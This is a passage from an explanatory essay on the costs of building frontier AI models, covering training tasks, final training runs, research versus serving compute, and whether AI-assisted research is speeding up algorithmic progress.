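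The start-up Mechanize argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that high-quality tasks are worth paying for. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million. Computation then costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. On those figures, spending $300 to check each task would pay for itself if it saved more than one task in eight from being useless. Mechanize sells environments, and $15 looks more like a customer's price than a developer's own cost, so the true saving is probably smaller. But given how many faults Dan and colleagues found, careful checking still looks like good value.

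AI developers have become more demanding about the data they buy. 虎嗅网 reports that they now test whether purchased data improves a model, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor.

Total spending on environments is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this possible spending with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026. Even allowing for OpenAI's larger size, environments probably cost far less than computation.

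Mercor's accounts give a firmer figure for part of the market. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue rose 70% to $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind AI products. The total includes evaluations and other kinds of training data, so it doesn't measure spending on environments alone.

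Shortly after mentioning a price of $2,000 per task, Foody says that some frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At that price, one such customer would spend $600 million in six months, more than Mercor received from all its model-building customers. Orders that large must be recent or rare, or the average task must cost much less.

For a smaller model, training tasks can cost more than the computation. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computation, and its score on corporate-law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The training tasks would have cost $360,000 at $200 each, or $3.6 million at $2,000 each, which is about seven times the cost of the computation. The gain is large at either price, although the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the corporate-law tasks.

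Scaffolds take little work by comparison. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of time horizons. A developer can also reuse an existing scaffold with a new model, whereas a training task loses its value once models can do it reliably.

Each task is likely to cost more as agents take on longer work. Foody expects developers to need tasks that would take a person 100 hours, or even 1,000. If an expert paid $150 an hour had to complete each one to show that it was possible, the labour alone would cost $15,000 or $150,000 per task. Total spending might not rise as steeply, because developers might need fewer tasks of that length and AI can help to prepare them.

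This expense falls mainly on the leading developers. Foody says that a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one has written, while a model at the frontier usually needs people to write tasks just beyond its ability. Agent training may therefore get cheaper for other developers even if it keeps getting more expensive for the leaders.

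## What it costs to develop a new frontier model

Leading developers spend most of their money on computing and a modest share on training tasks. Published figures for the cost of a model differ mainly in how much of that computing they include. The final training run for a frontier model, which produces the released version, tends to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing.

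### How to price a training run

A developer that owns its chips will use them for years, so only part of their price should count toward the cost of any one model. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours. Each hour of training then uses up about $0.86 of its value. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied a more careful version of this method to 45 models, each of which was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. It added 23% for the network between the chips, and then the cost of electricity. By this measure, the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), which compounds to about 1,100-fold over eight years.

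Another method is to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. The rent includes electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit. This method gave estimates about twice as high, but nearly the same growth rate, 2.6-fold a year.

Neither method includes staff pay. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* reports estimates that include both staff pay and the computing used for experiments, for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 67%, and energy 2% to 6%. A figure for the final run alone can therefore leave out half the cost of development or more.

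### Final runs in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, well above the older estimate. It also reports that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown only 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 3.4, which explains most of the growth in costs.

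The cost of the most expensive training run has risen more slowly. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record had grown only about tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023, roughly doubling each year. The chart covers only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate, and it may well leave out the most expensive runs because leading developers now publish so little about their training.

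Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, which puts a rough upper limit on what each of those models cost to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into dollars by dividing by the speed a chip reaches in practice and multiplying by the hourly rent. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but pretraining might reach a quarter of that. At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours, which costs $225 million at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If it made up half the operations and ran at a tenth of peak speed, the total would be about $390 million.

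Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. A simple calculation puts the cost at $1.1 billion if the chips were rented, or perhaps half that for a company using its own. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and newer chips should do the same work for less. But the estimated costs are all small compared with what the companies building frontier models spend on computing in a year.

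### Where the rest of the research money goes

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The total of $5 billion is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training to $2 billion for research. The documents gave $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. If it was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would be 8%. The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast.

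Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's training run from the likely size of the data centre, using satellite images among other evidence. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $370 million. That is most of the roughly $480 million for all the models OpenAI released or announced in the period.

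The spending totals for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are more reliable because both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from what the companies had published about their models, and matched each period's spending to the models released a quarter later.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
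|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training run could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. That figure is a little too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

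The rest of the money pays for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, tests of ideas that may not work, and models the company never releases. It also pays for chips that sit idle while research teams wait between runs or fix failed jobs. Final runs keep the hardware busier, so they probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

Data from one year per company can't show whether each new model needs more experiments than the last. OpenAI's figures come closest to showing a trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Comparing only the two final runs would suggest that flagship models were getting cheaper to build.

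### Research and customers on the same bill

A company's total computing bill includes the cost of serving its customers, which does not measure how hard the next model is to build. Separate figures for development and serving are available for a few companies and periods.

| Company | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
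| OpenAI | 2025 | about $9 billion | roughly the same | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic, Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion from a report in The Information. It calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40%, which puts that cost at 60% of the company's $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. The total is $6.8 billion. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) later gave the company's own figure for computing and infrastructure as $7.33 billion, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

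OpenAI and Anthropic also account for sales through cloud companies differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts all the revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only a fifth of the revenue from such sales and didn't pay for the computing. OpenAI's serving costs in the table are therefore lower than they would be under Anthropic's rules.

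In 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing was rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

Anthropic's filing of 2 November, made in preparation for a public share sale, gives exact numbers for that quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, reports computing and infrastructure expense of $9.86 billion for the quarter and $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves $2.05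 billion for the third quarter of that year.

| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.38 billion | $16.96 billion | 12.3 times |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.05 billion | $9.86 billion | 4.8 times |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | $1.48 | $0.58 | – |

The computing line covers both research and serving customers. If half of it went to research, Anthropic spent about as much on research computing in those three months as OpenAI did in all of 2024. The actual share may be lower, because serving twelve times as much business takes a lot of chips.

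Part of the increase reflects higher prices. About $5 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. If they cost 50% more, about $1.7 billion of the bill was the extra cost of renting at short notice. The short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations pushed the company to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had an operating margin of 15% before stock-based pay and the donation charge. On that basis, sales to customers were already paying for the research.

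OpenAI is much further from that point. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) calculates the loss from margins reported by The Wall Street Journal. Together, the revenue and loss imply costs of about $21 billion for the quarter. The loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so it grew even though revenue rose by about 50%. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. That would average $12.5 billion a quarter, or 60% of the implied third-quarter costs, but the reported results don't separate computing for research from computing for customers.

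### The capital cost of a cluster

Companies pay for data centres long before the models trained in them earn anything. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner writes off the $38 billion over five years, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, and a training run that used all of it for three months would account for $2.1 billion. The same chips could run experiments or serve customers for the other nine months.

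The capital cost is therefore much higher than the cost of any one model, but it does limit who can train the largest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this limit by renting nearly all their hardware, which commits them to years of payments to cloud companies and data-centre owners. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, compared with $518 billion in the earlier prospectus that leaked in September. Rijo says the payments stretch over about two decades.

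OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. That would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023.

### What it costs to catch up

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research computing in 2024 as MiniMax did in its reported year, and 23 times as much as Z.ai. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would rent about 8,000 chips for a year. Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only six or seven months behind the best closed models on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. The spending figures are from 2024 and 2025, and Z.ai has probably increased its budget since, so they don't show how much GLM-5.3 cost to develop.

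A follower can save the most by avoiding other people's failed experiments. It learns from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of the leading models. If a company had known exactly how to train each of OpenAI's 2024 models, it could in principle have skipped the experiments and paid $480 million instead of $5 billion. If followers save money this way, final runs should take up a much larger share of their budgets than of a leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction to some extent, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems reasonable given that it covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

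Distillation also saves money because a leading model writes much of the follower's training data. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If the average answer contained 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $650,000, less than half a percent of what MiniMax spent on research computing. Even if the answers were ten times as long, they would have cost much less than paying experts to write the same material.

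A developer that distills another model still has to pay for its own training, and distillation works only for skills that some other model already has. It therefore lowers the cost of matching existing frontier models but not the cost of developing the next one. It may even discourage spending on the next one if a leading developer expects rivals to copy its model before it has earned back the cost.

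Limits on chips raise costs for companies trying to catch up. Denain and Wu based their estimates for the Chinese companies on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China under American export rules. It has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips, so they assumed it would reach a smaller share of that speed in training. If a chip reaches 20% of its peak instead of 30%, the same run takes 50% longer.

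A shortage of chips can also lengthen the time between models. At the speed assumed for the H100, MiniMax's 8,000 chips would take about 19 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, even if none were used for experiments. Half as many chips would take more than three years. A developer with so few chips can train a smaller model, rely more on distillation or wait. Waiting would lengthen the release interval, but because of trade policy rather than the difficulty of building the model.

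Money is also a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. To stay close to the leaders, Chinese firms are spending far more relative to their revenue. In the periods in the table above, MiniMax spent 2.7 times its revenue on research computing and Z.ai spent nearly seven times, compared with 0.9 times for Anthropic.

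### Why higher spending need not mean greater difficulty

A company that expects better models to earn more will spend more on building them, even if the work is no harder than before. Suppose each doubling of research spending adds five points of capability, and each point brings in $100 million. The company then profits most by spending about $720 million. At that level, another 1% of spending costs $7.2 million and adds 0.072 points, which bring in about $7.2 million. If the market grows and each point becomes worth $1 billion, the best budget rises to about $7.2 billion, even though each doubling of spending still adds five points.

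If the work in this example gets harder, so that a doubling adds only 2.5 points, the best budget falls by half, to $3.6 billion, because each dollar achieves less.

Competition can reverse that result. If the company must gain ten points to keep up with a rival, it has to quadruple its spending when each doubling adds five points, but increase it 16-fold when each adds only 2.5. Real developers probably face a mix of the two situations, so rising spending could mean larger rewards, harder work or both.

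There is good evidence that expected rewards have driven much of the increase. Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so the lenders were betting on future sales. That bet looks reasonable so far, since Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual rate of revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August.

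In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to raise more money from investors by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about six quarters of computing at the third-quarter rate.

Customer demand also pushes spending up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Chips and software are improving, but usage is growing faster.

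A rising cost per point of capability doesn't by itself show that models are getting harder to build. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, while its yearly gain on the ECI rose from about 13 points to about 22 in late 2025. If research spending grew as fast as total spending, each point cost about 2.4 times as much as the year before. But the cost per point would also rise in the earlier example, where difficulty doesn't change. A company keeps buying capability until the last point costs as much as it is worth, so it pays more per point when points become more valuable.

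## Whether better methods are getting harder to find

Comparing the pace of progress with the amount of research behind it tests difficulty more directly than measuring the cost of each point of capability.

### Research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate of some output divided by the research effort that produced the growth. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured it for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by about 94%.

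For AI, the usual measure of output is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in efficiency at about threefold a year. It assumes that research effort, mainly staff and the chips used for experiments, has also tripled each year. On those figures, efficiency grows at the same rate each year while research effort triples, so research productivity falls by two-thirds a year. In chipmaking, it fell by an average of about 7% a year.

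Counting doublings gives a similar result. Chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades while research effort doubled about four times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. In AI, efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of effort. Some of the difference may come from haste, since a field that triples its effort every year probably duplicates a lot of work. The AI figures are also much less certain than the chip figures.

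### How fast methods have improved

The standard historical estimate of how fast methods have improved comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of earlier language models and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a reduction of about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade.

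Ho has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that the 2024 model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess for all of training, including reinforcement learning, is still a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

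*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates that seem to agree more closely, with halving times of six to eight months. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and another, by Gundlach and colleagues, is for the cost of running models rather than training them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most single changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested accounted for a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for expert sub-networks, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to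 about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The biggest change of the period was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's models. A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as computation grows, so its advantage widens. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, a typical budget in 2023, gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Including Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, and the smaller improvements, brings the total to about 3,360-fold.

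Measured efficiency can rise without any new discovery. Suppose a method's advantage over an older one doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. A company that adopts the method and then trains with ten times as much computation will measure a doubling in efficiency relative to the older method. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of increasingly large transformers with expert sub-networks improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve when compared with ordinary transformers. A steady historical trend in efficiency could therefore hide a slowdown in discovery, as long as training budgets kept growing.

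This argument depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and 2023 training budgets were about 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments. The experiments also did not vary the data. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale. But Patel and Han, who did vary the data, measured a joint gain from data and model recipes of only 1.57-fold a year in their small models. They suspect that many of the gains would appear only in larger ones.

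### A contest with a public log

Since May 2024 programmers have competed to train a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters, as quickly as possible. The training text, target loss and hardware are fixed. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start to under three minutes by January 2025. Contestants had by then introduced Muon, an algorithm for adjusting the parameters, and a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another.

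Later records have brought smaller gains. Up to about the twelfth record, each doubling of the number of records cut the time by about 43%. After that, each doubling cut it by about 31%. The number of records is a poor measure of effort, but METR also tested its expenditure horizon on this contest, and by then each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work. At that rate, halving the time again would take about 1,100 hours, or more than half a working year for one person.

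The contest shows how improvements run out on one fixed problem. Frontier researchers can move to larger models, new data and new kinds of training, none of which the contest's rules allow. Contestants can also tune a method to one model size and one type of chip, and it may be useless elsewhere. Ideas are easier to test in the contest, though, because a run takes minutes, while nobody can try thousands of ideas at the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

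The decline is harder to see over a longer period. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year.

### Capability gained per doubling of effort

The ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year while Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so the ECI has risen about 7 points for each doubling of spending. At that rate, each point takes about 10% more spending than the one before.

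To see whether 7 is better or worse than before, we need the same figure for earlier years. Epoch AI's comparison gives 8 points a year in the two years before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Company spending has no matching series for the earlier period, so the table uses other inputs that have estimates for both periods. For staff growth, it uses the middle of a two- to threefold range.

| Input | Yearly growth, before and after | Points per doubling, before | Points per doubling, after |
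|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in frontier training runs | 5 times, 5 times | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Cost of the final training run | 2.4 times, 3.5 times | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Staff at frontier developers | 2.5 times, 2.5 times | 6.1 | 11.3 |

The gain per doubling rose in every row, by about 30% to 90%. The size of the rise is only approximate, because the growth rates are averages over periods that don't exactly match the two halves of the index, but its direction is more certain. With total spending growing fourfold a year, the later gain is 7.5 points per doubling. The earlier gain would be higher than that only if spending had been growing less than about 2.1-fold a year, which is unlikely because the number of staff alone was growing at least that fast.

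The choice of capability measure matters at least as much. If an input grew equally fast in both periods, the gain per doubling of that input changed by the same factor as the pace of progress. That factor is 1.9 on the ECI, 1.4 in Epoch AI's analysis of METR's time horizons, and 1 (no change) on WeirdML V2. ECI points may also not represent equal amounts of progress across the scale. If a point above 130, roughly the record when the pace changed, represented half as much progress as a point below it, the gain per doubling of 6.5 in the first row would become 3.2, slightly less than in the earlier period.

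These results don't separate the effects of better methods from those of more computation. Cunningham and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of computation and found a slope equivalent to about 4.5 ECI points per doubling. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in computation should have added about 10 points a year even without better methods. The index gained only 8 points a year before April 2024, so that slope can't hold for both periods. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 doesn't settle the question either without figures for computation.

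### AI's share of the research

AI now does some of the research, so counting staff and chips may miss part of the effort. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure how much this matters.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

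METR concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Its main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the ECI, is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

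METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80%. METR notes that the company described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mention hiring, and one calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher favours an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted. The benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend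 to other work.

Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In August it said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

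### How much extra labour a doubling takes

Cotra estimates that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two for the pace of progress to double, so the doubling doesn't show that better methods have become easier to find. If training computation is growing no faster than before, the whole acceleration must come from better methods, which must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold.

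If that is right, ten times the labour produced twice the progress, so progress per unit of labour fell by four-fifths. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided AI adds research labour faster than progress per unit of labour falls.

Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports have been unreliable in the past. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, gives the researchers' estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as fourfold. Todd thought 1.6-fold more realistic, which would raise the overall pace only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

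AI labour also costs money. Using a chart published by OpenAI, dprkay estimates that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was spending $7,500 a day on tokens by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. That comes to about $1.9 million over 250 working days at customer prices, or $190,000 if OpenAI's own costs are a tenth of those prices.

### From better models to faster research

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks whether this process could keep speeding up even if the supply of computing power stopped growing. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback into three stages. Better models give a company more research labour. That labour adds to its total research effort, which also includes experiments. The extra effort produces better models.

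Davidson's view of the first stage changed most after METR's assessment, because research labour had grown much more than Davidson would have expected from the rise in capability scores. The evidence on the second stage is weaker. Progress accelerated without faster growth in training computation, which is evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, but computation could still limit progress to several times today's pace. On the third stage, some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have happened because progress became easier, so a given amount of research may produce more progress than Davidson had thought.

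Anyone who doubts that AI gave Anthropic much extra labour has to explain the faster progress in another way, such as more hiring or better returns on the same research. They therefore have more reason to think that better methods had become easier to find.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the same loop into a condition that can be checked. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. If r is 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%, so a normal year's gain of 14 or 15 points would have to multiply total effort by seven or eight.

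For comparison, the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported came after a rise of about 16 points, or a speed-up of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, and conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself. But their threshold depends on how fast methods have been improving, as the next table shows. The table assumes that research effort triples each year.

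| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Increase in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3 times (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, 9% per point would already be enough to pass the threshold. But the staff's estimate is probably too high, so this result is a reason to distrust the calculation rather than to believe that the threshold has been passed. Cunningham and colleagues also wrote in September, before METR's assessment came out, and they expect the benefit of each extra point to keep growing.

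### Experiments as the next bottleneck

AI can write and check code much faster than people, but training experiments still take time on chips. How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can replace experiments. The table compares Cotra's assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour with two simple cases in which experiments take a fixed share of a project's time and AI speeds up only the rest.

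| Speed-up of labour | Square root of labour | Experiments take a fifth of the time | Experiments take half of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.8 times | 2.0 times |

METR's result is hard to reconcile with the last column, where methods can never improve more than twice as fast as before. It doesn't show which of the other two is right, because they differ little until labour has sped up far more than tenfold. A company could therefore see no sign of a bottleneck until shortly before it mattered.

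The case for a bottleneck is stronger if good methods show their value only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look unimpressive in a small test, or even worse than the old one. At the rental prices used earlier, a trial at 1% of the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $2.3 million, so testing 100 ideas costs as much as the full run. If AI produced ten times as many ideas worth testing at that scale, testing them would cost more than $2 billion. Meanwhile, the world's supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

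AI models that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The limit may not be close. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Better researchers may also waste fewer experiments. According to Patel and Han, Ryan Greenblatt remarked that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find just by testing. Some of those tests may not need large models.

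Factors other than computation could also limit progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it. Some kinds of improvement also have a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can at most double in speed. If AI helps mainly with problems of that kind, progress could speed up for a while and then stall.

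One earlier attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experiments was inconclusive, partly because the data were poor. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier approach: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If the managers expected little from more researchers alone, Anthropic's doubling would be a poor guide to the effect of the next tenfold increase in AI labour.
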